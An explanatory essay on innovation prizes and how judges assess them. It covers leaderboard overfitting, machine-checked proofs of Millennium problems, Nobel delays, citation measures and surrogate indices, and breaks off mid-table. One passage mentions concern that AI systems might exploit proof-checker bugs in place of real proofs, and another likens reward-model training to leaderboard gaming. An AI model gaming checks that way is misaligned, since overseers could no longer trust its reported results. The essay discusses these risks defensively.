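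The Progressive Automotive X Prize combined a measurable condition with one that was much harder to judge. According to MIT News' *Innovation prizes*, it offered $10 million for cars that exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon and that a company could manufacture commercially. Judges could measure fuel use on a track, but they could assess commercial production only from plans. Three teams shared the money in September 2010, but none of their cars went into mass production. That December, Nissan began selling the Leaf, a mass-produced electric car that would have narrowly missed the fuel target because American regulators rated it at 99 miles per gallon equivalent.

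In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied this contest in detail and compared it with economic theory and government policy on prizes. They found that the contest differed from both, partly because the specifications were more complicated to define than theorists had assumed. They also thought theorists had neglected governance, meaning who runs the contest and settles questions the rules leave open. Measuring fuel use more accurately does not remove such questions.

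The modern Longitude Prize shows that a good result can still be far from achieving the sponsor's purpose. In 2014 the British public chose antibiotic resistance as the prize's subject from six options. The prize offered £8 million for an accurate and affordable test for bacterial infections, in the hope that doctors would prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics and resistance would spread more slowly. In June 2024 the judges awarded it to Sysmex Astrego for a urinary tract infection test that can detect bacteria in about 15 minutes and identify an effective antibiotic within 45.

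The winning test addresses one common kind of infection, and there is little public evidence so far of its effect on prescribing. That effect depends on whether clinics buy the test, patients and doctors wait for the result, and doctors act on it. The judges could not have observed any of this when they made the award. Even a large fall in prescribing would take time to affect resistance, which also depends on antibiotic use elsewhere.

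### When contestants can learn the test

Contests scored by computer have an additional weakness, which researchers call leaderboard overfitting. Organisers usually keep some data hidden, score each submission against it and publish the scores on a leaderboard. Each score reveals a little about the hidden data, so a contestant who submits many times can use the scores to fit that data and climb the leaderboard without getting better at the task.

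Suppose the hidden data consists of *n* yes-or-no answers and a contestant guesses at random. The expected score is 50 percent, and scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). With 1,000 answers, that is about 1.6 percentage points. A contestant who makes *k* random submissions and keeps the best can expect a score somewhat below

½ + √(ln *k* / 2*n*).

This grows slowly with *k*. The contestant can do better by reversing the answers in every submission that scored below 50 percent, so that all submissions are slightly better than chance, and then taking a majority vote on each answer. The expected score is then approximately Φ(0.8 × √(*k*/*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 1,000 hidden answers, the results are roughly as follows.

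| Random submissions | Best single score | Score after voting | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Someone who knows nothing about the subject can therefore reach 79 percent on the leaderboard. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. Honest contestants can accidentally produce a weaker version of the effect if they keep whichever changes happen to raise their score.

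The most reliable remedy is a second hidden set whose scores contestants don't see until the contest is over. Netflix split its hidden ratings into two halves of about 1.4 million each, published scores on one half and used the other to choose the winner. At the end of the contest, The Ensemble led BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the public leaderboard, with an error of 0.8553 to 0.8554, but the two teams tied at 0.8567 on the second half. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted about twenty minutes earlier.

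Both teams scored worse on the second half, mostly because it was harder to predict rather than because of overfitting. Netflix's original software also did worse there, by 0.0011, compared with 0.0013 and 0.0014 for the two teams. The teams could not learn much from their scores because there were so many hidden ratings and they could submit only once a day.

Limiting feedback also helps. Organisers can restrict the number of submissions or round the scores. Blum and Hardt proposed publishing a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, which hides small accidental gains. Submission limits work only if contestants obey them. In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used multiple accounts to make at least 200 submissions, despite a limit of two a week.

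In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public scores with scores on the second hidden set in more than a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most contestants are trying to solve the problem rather than attack the scoring system, and many of the hidden sets were large. The risk of overfitting is greater when the hidden set is small or when a program can make submissions automatically. Training an AI system against a fixed reward model resembles automatic submission, because the system receives a score on every attempt.

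A contest can also use new data each time. Works in Progress gives the example of CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The organisers use shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so teams can't succeed by memorising the answers from earlier rounds. CASP has contributed to large improvements in these predictions without a large cash prize. But a second hidden set of data or a new round of proteins only helps keep the scoring reliable. The sponsor may still not want everything that wins, as happened at Netflix, which scored its contest soundly but did not want the whole winning system.

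### Precise conditions and loose ones

A precise winning condition tells contestants what to do and makes it hard for a judge to refuse payment unfairly. It also encourages contestants to ignore anything the sponsor forgot to include, such as the cost of running the winning system. A loose condition lets the judge consider what the sponsor left out, but contestants must trust the judge. The choice partly depends on how the contest ends. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* points out that if a prize goes to the first person to reach a fixed goal, that goal must be very clear. The goal can be vaguer in a contest with a fixed deadline, because judges only have to compare the entries, but they may find that none is satisfactory.

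Loose conditions are particularly risky for contestants who have to spend years on the work. By 1765 Harrison had spent decades on his clocks and could not recover that time if the Board asked for more. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side can demand better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot use elsewhere. Khan argues that when a sponsor withholds a prize from someone who has met its conditions, later inventors also expect less from prizes.

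A sponsor can reduce the conflict by paying in stages. The first payment can depend on a precise technical test, and later payments on whether other people can make the product and want to use it. The Board adopted something like this in 1765, but only after Harrison had passed the original test. The American refrigerator contest announced both stages at the start, so Whirlpool knew what it was risking. An advance market commitment also sets out both stages at the start.

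Small payments along the way let the Board support promising work before it knew exactly what a finished solution would look like. Works in Progress argues that the Board achieved more through these development grants than through the £20,000 reward, which attracted no worthy candidate for 23 years. With grants, however, the sponsor takes back some of the risk that a prize was supposed to transfer to contestants.

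No set of stages will cover every case, so the rules should also state who will interpret them, what evidence that person may request and how a contestant can appeal. The Millennium Prizes in mathematics leave room for judgement even when the goal is to prove a stated theorem. Harrison asked for someone he chose to check the Jamaica calculations, and for a copy of the results. By his account, the Board refused both requests, and he did not see the calculations for three years. Granting the requests would have taken the Board very little effort, and would have let the two sides argue about the allowance for the watch's daily error before the second voyage instead of after it.

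## Why has a machine-checked proof not yet won a mathematics prize?

In 2026 AI systems settled two famous problems that each carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and software checked both proofs. By early December the institute had paid nobody. Much of the dispute over the longitude prize concerned measurement, such as how far Harrison's watch had drifted and where Jamaica was. A mathematical proof leaves less room for that kind of dispute, because a proof assistant can check that each step follows from earlier ones. If judges withhold the money when nobody doubts a proof, they must want something besides correctness.

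### What the Clay Institute asks for

The financier Landon Clay founded the Institute with the mathematician Arthur Jaffe in 1998, and in 2000 it named seven unsolved "Millennium" problems. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, in force since September 2018, a solution has to get through four stages:

1. A "qualifying outlet" publishes it. This normally means a refereed journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and referees who know the field.
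2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. The Institute decides that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The evidence can include articles, conferences and other awards.
4. If the Institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and decides after reading their report.

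Authors cannot submit solutions to the Institute, which reasons that a plausible answer to one of these problems would be "effectively unmissable". It does not explain its decisions and normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years.

The Institute also gives "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone published earlier. It may name those people in the citation or give them part of the prize. If it cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may pay nobody.

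An older prize shows why a sponsor might want to keep its distance from contestants. Paul Wolfskehl, a German mathematician, left 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Göttingen's academy of sciences announced the prize in 1908 and received 621 attempts in the first year. Edmund Landau, a Göttingen professor, had students fill in printed cards with the page and line of the first mistake. By the 1970s the correspondence filled about three metres of shelf.

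The Göttingen rules already required a two-year wait and excluded unpublished manuscripts. But they counted any work on sale in a bookshop as published, so an amateur could qualify by paying a printer, and many people sent unpublished manuscripts anyway. The Clay Institute relies on journals to find the first mistake in a proof.

Andrew Wiles won the Wolfskehl Prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and the referees did more than the waiting period to ensure that his proof was correct. He announced it in June 1993. A question from one of the journal's referees exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, with help from Richard Taylor. The proof appeared in 1995, nobody found a significant error in the next two years, and Göttingen paid him in 1997. The first complete computer-checked proof came in 2026, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written one in 11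 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, a widely used proof assistant. By then mathematicians had relied on the theorem for three decades.

### Perelman and Hamilton

The Institute has awarded one Millennium Prize, for the Poincaré conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, has the same basic shape as a three-dimensional sphere. In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, a process that evens out the curvature of a space much as the flow of heat evens out temperature. He hoped to use it to turn any such space into a sphere, but the curvature could become infinite along the way and he could not control every case. Grigori Perelman, working in St Petersburg, overcame that obstacle in three papers posted online in 2002 and 2003.

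Perelman never sent the papers to a journal. Other mathematicians spent several years filling in the details and published long explanations from 2006 onwards. The Institute waited for others to understand the proof, accepted their work in place of ordinary publication, and awarded him the prize in March 2010.

Perelman turned the money down. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the Institute had not also given the prize to Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. He also told a Russian news agency that he disagreed with the organised mathematical community's decisions more generally. The rules of the time already allowed the Institute to include the author of earlier work. Its choice is defensible, since Hamilton had worked on the problem for twenty years without finishing it, but Perelman's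 proof depended on Hamilton's Ricci flow. By 2010 nobody seriously disputed the proof, so a machine check would not have helped the Institute decide what Hamilton deserved.

### Navier–Stokes

The same question about earlier work came up in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced that such a flow can in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean.

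The singularity is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force in a proof that smoothness can fail, but not in a proof that it always holds. OpenAI's result therefore answers the Institute's question, but leaves open whether a fluid can form such a singularity without an outside force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao was discussing a readable but incomplete proof of the unforced case by November.

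OpenAI wrote that it did not intend to claim the prize. This may have little formal effect, because the Institute takes no claims. The money can hardly have mattered to OpenAI. Its researcher Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, and Daily Baltic estimates at least $10 million. The Institute's list of problems may have mattered more, because OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem before concentrating on this one. Publicity seems to have mattered more than money here, as it did at the agricultural shows.

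The agents built on a great deal of human work. The Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the force on each flow was smooth but the combined force was not, so their results did not meet the conditions of the official problem. The AI-assisted work fixed this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also names Fan Zheng among those whose strategy the proof closely follows.

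Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also used AI models to extend the Madrid method. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof for the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI had started its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's work with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before the pair released it, and points out that the proofs differ considerably. But it acknowledges that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot easily test either account, because the model is not public.

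The Institute would have to consider all of this before making an award. Its rules prescribe no formal method of dividing credit, and Lean has no bearing on how to divide it. The Lean check also may not cover the argument that referees would read. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is still proved, but a journal that published the written proof would need to check it separately.

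### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It is equivalent to the statement that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √*x* log *x*.

Alpöge found his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude in about six weeks, and he released it as some 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note instead of a paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

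Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions that it had to meet:

- **The formal statement is the right one.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same result.
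- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that nobody had quietly altered a definition to make the theorem easier.
- **The logic is valid.** Several separately written checkers accepted every step.

The last condition had become a concern during the year. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people worried an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen any system do this unprompted, but he responded to the worry by building a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers used this checker on Alpöge's code.

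The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but wrote that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It accepted that its rules came from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but said that the principles behind them still hold. Those principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the Institute had not decided what to do (Forshaw, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026).

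The simplest reason that neither proof has won is that too little time has passed. Even if a suitable journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year wait would have run until September 2028. For the Riemann hypothesis, there is no paper to publish. The Institute can relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct, and the Lean check is a very strong reason for them to say so. But that exception does not cover the two-year wait or the requirement of general acceptance. To pay sooner, the Institute would have to change its rules, which it has the power to do.

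### Should the Institute pay for a proof nobody understands?

If the wait exists to catch mistakes, there is little reason to keep it for a proof like Alpöge's. Human referees are slower and less certain than machine checking. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales and a large team removed the remaining doubt in 2014 with a formal proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

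Paying on verified correctness would also protect solvers from a judge who asks for more after the test, as the Board of Longitude did with Harrison. The 2018 rules mention only general acceptance, not "understanding", and the Institute has not explained how many people must understand the proof, or how well. Mathematicians already accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have declared "full confidence" in the proof. But Alpöge's case is only partly comparable to Harrison's, because the Institute announced its wide discretion years before Alpöge began, and he spent weeks on the problem with his employer's model, whereas Harrison spent decades on his clocks.

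The case for waiting depends on why the Institute offered the prize. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and thousands of published results assume it. The proof made those results secure as soon as the checks were complete, which is a large benefit. But the Institute chose its problems because it expected their solutions to require ideas that would be useful elsewhere. People cannot yet take such ideas from Alpöge's proof, because nobody can explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and if he is right, the wait may be short. AI systems may be able to build on the Lean code before any person understands it, a possibility the Institute's statement does not address.

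The difficulty of assigning credit gives the Institute a better reason to wait. It has promised to ask whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights, and it cannot answer that for an argument that nobody can follow. Experts could trace the Navier–Stokes proof to Madrid within days because they recognised the strategy. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so dozens of mathematicians may have a claim to credit like Hamilton's. If the Institute paid now, it would be guessing whose work mattered. Understanding the argument will not by itself settle who deserves credit, since mathematicians understood Perelman's proof well and he still thought the Institute had divided the credit wrongly.

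Future incentives are another reason to require more than a passed check. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck if AI can generate proofs in huge numbers. Explanations would then be scarcer than proofs, and a prize for any proof that Lean accepts would give AI developers no reason to provide them. Withholding the prize gives the solver a reason to explain the proof, but gives no reward to others who explain it. The Institute gave no share of the Poincaré prize to the mathematicians who spent years making Perelman's papers readable. If it wants people to understand the Riemann proof, a separate prize for the first explanation that other number theorists can follow would reward that work more directly than a delay.

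## How long must a judge wait to know what a discovery was worth?

The Clay Institute waits two years so that mathematicians can examine a proof. Judging what a discovery is worth usually takes longer, because other people have to find a use for it first. Alfred Nobel seems to have expected judges to know sooner. In his 1895 will, he left most of his fortune for annual prizes to those who had brought humankind the greatest benefit "during the preceding year".

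The committees that award the Nobel Prizes have rarely taken Nobel's wish to reward recent work literally. Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, they should reward the most recent achievements, and older work only if its significance "has not become apparent until recently", so a forty-year-old discovery can still qualify. The statutes also require that experience or expert scrutiny has shown the work to be outstandingly important. Lindahl, in *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes*, notes that this requirement tends to conflict with Nobel's wish, because original ideas often meet resistance before other scientists accept them. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) cites a count in which only four physics prizes came within a year of the discovery.

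### How the wait has grown

In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) measured the time between the main publication behind each science prize and the award. Long waits, once the exception, are now common in physics, chemistry and medicine.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
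|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The wait grew by about 1.2 percent a year in physics, a rate that doubles it in roughly 58 years, and by 0.8 percent in chemistry and medicine, which doubles it in roughly 87. A later analysis, Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* (2023), put the average wait over the previous decade at 30 years in chemistry, the longest of the three fields, and 26 in medicine, the shortest.

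These figures depend on which event the wait is measured from. Francis Halzen won the 2026 physics prize for IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records particles called neutrinos. He first presented the idea in 1988, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) dates the detector's completion to 2011. The prize came 38 years after the idea and at most about 15 years after the discovery. Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai won the chemistry prize for reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules. The Academy's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) dates the rewarded steps to 1986, 1995 and 2003, so the wait was between 23 and 40 years, depending on the step. Shoba's *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (2026) traces the medicine prize, awarded for controlling nerve cells with light, to key papers of 2002 and 2003.

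Some of this time is spent waiting for evidence. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their theories of how particles acquire mass in 1964. Physicists at the CERN laboratory found the predicted particle in 2012, and Higgs and Englert won the prize a year later. A committee can move quickly when a good test already exists. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared in the 2024 chemistry prize four years after their program AlphaFold2 far outperformed its rivals at CASP, the protein-prediction contest.

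Researchers disagree about why the average wait has grown. Becattini and colleagues suspect that major discoveries have become rarer, which would force committees to look further into the past. But a queue could also form if good discoveries arrive faster than prizes can reward them, since each prize can reward at most two a year. The delay would then mostly reflect the length of the queue, not how long judging takes. Becattini and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because they see no recent increase in discoveries on the scale of relativity. That argument is not very strong, since such a discovery may take decades to recognise. They also note that graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, won quickly, but a committee with a long queue could still reward an obvious case early.

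### Two mistakes that waiting did not prevent

The Danish pathologist Johannes Fibiger found growths in the stomachs of rats that carried a small parasitic worm. He fed infected cockroaches to healthy rats, some of which developed similar growths, and in 1913 he reported that the worm caused cancer. This looked like the first reliable way to produce cancer in a laboratory. The Nobel committee's experts disagreed about the work's importance, and the Karolinska Institute delayed the 1926 prize for a year before giving it to him.

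Fibiger was wrong. His rats' diet was short of vitamin A, and that deficiency alone damages the stomach lining. When Claude Hitchcock and Elexious Bell repeated the experiment in 1952 with better control of the diet, the worms did not produce cancer. The committee had also considered Katsusaburo Yamagiwa, a better candidate, who had worked with Koichi Ichikawa in Tokyo and produced real cancers in 1915 by repeatedly painting coal tar on rabbits' ears. Yamagiwa died in 1930 without a prize.

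The 1949 prize in medicine had more serious consequences. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist António Egas Moniz began treating psychiatric patients by having a surgeon cut nerve fibres in the brain's frontal lobes, an operation later known as lobotomy. He reported in 1936 that seven of his first twenty patients had recovered, seven had improved and six had not changed. But he had followed them for only weeks and had no comparison group. The operation left many later patients apathetic or unable to live independently, and it killed some. American surgeons performed about 5,000 lobotomies in 1949. The prize gave the operation prestige, but lobotomy was already widespread, so it is hard to say how many operations the prize caused.

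Bengt Jansson, a Swedish psychiatrist, defended the award in a 1998 article for the Nobel Prize's website, arguing that doctors in the 1940s had few alternatives for severely ill patients. The first effective antipsychotic drug, chlorpromazine, came into use in 1952. Jansson's argument is a reasonable defence of doctors who tried the operation, but a weaker one of the committee, which honoured Moniz for discovering the operation's "therapeutic value" when nobody had measured that value properly.

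Both committees waited about thirteen years after the first publication, a normal delay for the time, though people often cite these awards as examples of judging too soon. Waiting protects a judge only if somebody uses the time to look for evidence that would change the verdict, and in each case the necessary comparison was missing. Testing Fibiger's claim required comparing rats on an adequate diet with and without the worm, and testing Moniz's required following similar patients with and without the operation for several years. Either comparison could have been finished well before the award.

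### What waiting costs

The Nobel statutes exclude anyone who died before the decision. Robert Brout developed the theory of mass with Englert but died in 2011, a year before CERN found the particle. Ralph Steinman, an immunologist, died three days before the medicine committee announced his prize in 2011. The committee had not known of his death, and the award stood.

This problem becomes more serious as laureates get older. Their average age rose from about 50 in the early twentieth century to 67.9 in 2001–2026, according to Du and Wang (2026), who compiled data on 664 science laureates for a Chinese news outlet. Becattini and colleagues projected that by 2100 the average physics or chemistry laureate would be older than the American life expectancy. The trend cannot continue indefinitely under the present rules, because candidates who die become ineligible. The published averages probably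 understate how long recognition takes, since they include only people who lived to receive it. Santo Fortunato, one of Becattini's co-authors, has suggested reconsidering the ban on posthumous awards. Lifting it would correct the historical record but do little to encourage researchers who expect to die before their work is recognized.

A distant reward is a weaker incentive even for someone who is sure to collect it. Economists calculate its present value by discounting. If money today can grow at a yearly rate *r*, a payment of *X* in *t* years is worth

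*X* / (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

today. The table applies this to a prize of 1 million.

| Years until payment | Value today at 3% a year | Value today at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 744,000 | 386,000 |
| 20 | 554,000 | 149,000 |
| 40 | 307,000 | 22,000 |

The lower rate might suit a government or a wealthy foundation. The higher rate is closer to what would suit a young researcher with debts or a company whose investors expect a high return. At 10 percent, a sponsor would have to promise about 6.7 million in twenty years to match 1 million today.

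Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the judge learns in the meantime and how patient the researcher is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge can correctly identify work as good or bad 60 percent of the time now and 90 percent of the time in twenty years. The judge pays 1 million for any work that seems good. If the judge decides now, doing good work instead of bad raises a researcher's chance of payment from 40 to 60 percent, which is worth 200,000. If the judge waits, the chance rises from 10 to 90 percent, which is worth 800,000 in twenty years. Discounted to today, that is about 443,000 at 3 percent a year but only 119,000 at 10 percent. Waiting therefore gives a patient researcher more reason to do good work, but gives an impatient one less.

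The calculation treats researchers as if they worked for money, but evidence from agricultural shows and scientific prizes suggests that recognition matters more. People presumably also value recognition less if it will come when they are 80. The calculation also leaves out the award's effect on everyone else. Jin and colleagues found that topics grew most after a prize for recent work, so a late award may direct other scientists to a subject after the best time to enter it. A mistaken early award can direct them to the wrong subject or encourage a harmful treatment.

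### Can early citations replace the wait?

Funders and universities rarely wait twenty years to judge research. They often count how many times other papers cite it in its first few years. This method fails badly for papers known as sleeping beauties, which attract little attention for a long time and then a great deal.

Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line on the way. Their "beauty coefficient" is

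*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*),

where *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper that gains one extra citation each year until it reaches 20 a year has a *B* of zero, because it never leaves the line. A paper with no citations for two decades and then 20 in year 20 has a *B* of 190.

One of the highest scores belongs to a 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on making graphite oxide, one of the longest-sleeping papers in chemistry. Its citations took off only around 2007, when researchers wanted graphite oxide for making graphene, a use no reader in 1958 could have foreseen. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, who had isolated graphene in 2004, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2010, one of the quickest recent prizes in the field.

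Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, whose recognition is delayed. The most extreme cases tended to become important outside the discipline in which they appeared, so an expert in the original field would have been badly placed to spot them. Ke and colleagues note that existing citation models could not predict them either.

It also matters whose attention the judge counts. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the same coefficient for about 850,000 papers, once using citations from other papers and once using those from patents. The correlation between the two was only 0.09, so papers that scientists recognised late were hardly more likely than others to be recognised late by inventors.

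Still, a judge need not keep every neglected paper under review indefinitely. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that the longer a paper has been deeply neglected, the less likely it is to gain attention later, and that this chance falls steeply. Most uncited papers remain uncited. Someone who reviews them after thirty years will find a few valuable ones, but only after a great deal of reading.

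The evidence suggests that a short citation window is especially likely to miss good papers that are unusual, which does more harm than missing good papers at random. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. They followed the citations of just over a million articles from 2001. Novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited when the window was short, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

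Over the long run the result reversed. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of ranking among the most-cited 1 percent of their field and year. They were also more likely to be cited by other papers that became highly cited. A funder that compares researchers after three years would therefore tend to mark down a group that later produces more than its share of major successes.

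If a comparable ordinary paper has a 1 percent chance of becoming a big hit, 40 percent higher odds raise a highly novel paper's chance to only about 1.4 percent. Almost all highly novel papers still fail to become hits, so judging a paper by its novelty is a poor substitute for waiting. The novelty measure may also partly reflect work that crosses disciplines, which can take longer to find readers whether or not the idea is new. Long-run success is also measured in citations, which are only a proxy for value.

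### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

Economists have a more careful way to use early evidence. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set it out in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a late one, and their method combines several. Suppose a foundation wants to know whether a new kind of grant will produce more valuable research after twenty years:

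1. It collects older projects whose twenty-year results people already know, along with early outcomes such as citations, successful replications and use by companies.
2. It uses these projects to estimate the average late result for each combination of early outcomes. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. It gives the new grant to some applicants at random, waits two or three years and calculates the index for everyone.
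4. It subtracts the average index of the applicants without the grant from the average of those with it. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that had assigned welfare recipients at random. They had nine years of employment records, so they could check the prediction against what happened. The first year and a half of employment was enough to estimate the programme's average effect over all nine years. This estimate was more precise than one from the full records, with a standard error 35 percent smaller.

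The method depends on two assumptions. The first, a strong one, is that the early outcomes capture the grant's entire long-term effect, so that among projects with identical early outcomes, knowing which ones received the new grant doesn't help predict the late result. The second is that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the old projects as in the new ones. The job-training programme suited the method because having a job this year is closely related to having one in five years. A grant that led someone to a bacterium like *Thermus aquaticus* would break the first assumption, since most of the bacterium's value came through a technique invented only after the early outcomes were available.

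A plausible surrogate can mislead badly, as a case from medicine shows. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats they had already suppressed. By the time of the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate but also harmed patients in some way it did not capture.

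Goodhart's law applies once a funder pays people according to the index. Suppose that in the old data each early citation was associated with 10 units of eventual value. A laboratory that gets 20 extra citations from friends raises its predicted value by 200 units without producing anything. Using several early outcomes makes this harder, especially if some are hard to fake, such as a replication by an independent laboratory. But researchers will focus on whichever outcome raises the index with the least effort.

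The method is also better suited to judging programmes than people. Errors about individual projects can cancel out in an average over thousands of grants, and the job-training result was an average of this kind. A prize committee has to choose one discovery, and the early outcomes of the discoveries it most wants to find may look the least impressive.

A funder that uses such an index can keep following a random sample of projects for the full twenty years and revise the weights if the predictions fail. This is worth doing, but if researchers began to inflate their early outcomes today, the funder might pay them for two decades before it had proof from the late results.

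## How well do expert panels pick, and whom do they favour?

A funder that distrusts early citations can ask experts instead, as most research funders and prize committees do. Experts can see merits in a proposal that no citation count would reveal, but they also make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, and another panel would make different ones. Others come from biases towards certain people or ideas, which a larger panel of similar experts would share.

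### How much random error costs

Suppose a judge has to pick the best of 100 proposals. The proposals' true values follow a bell curve, and the judge's score for each is its true value plus a random error that varies just as much. On average, the best of the 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical proposal, but the one with the highest score is only about 1.8 standard deviations better.

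The highest score usually belongs to a proposal that is both good and lucky. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so scores vary more than true values by a factor of √2, and the highest score is about 3.5. On average, only half of that 3.5 is real. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option tends to be worse than its estimate even when the estimates are unbiased. A funder that treats the winner's score as its true value will therefore usually overestimate the proposal, even if the judges have no favourites.

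Averaging the scores of several judges helps because their errors partly cancel. If *k* judges make independent errors, the expected true value of the top-scored proposal is about

2.5 × √(*k* / (*k* + 1)).

| Judges per proposal | Expected true value, independent errors | Expected true value, half of the error variance shared |
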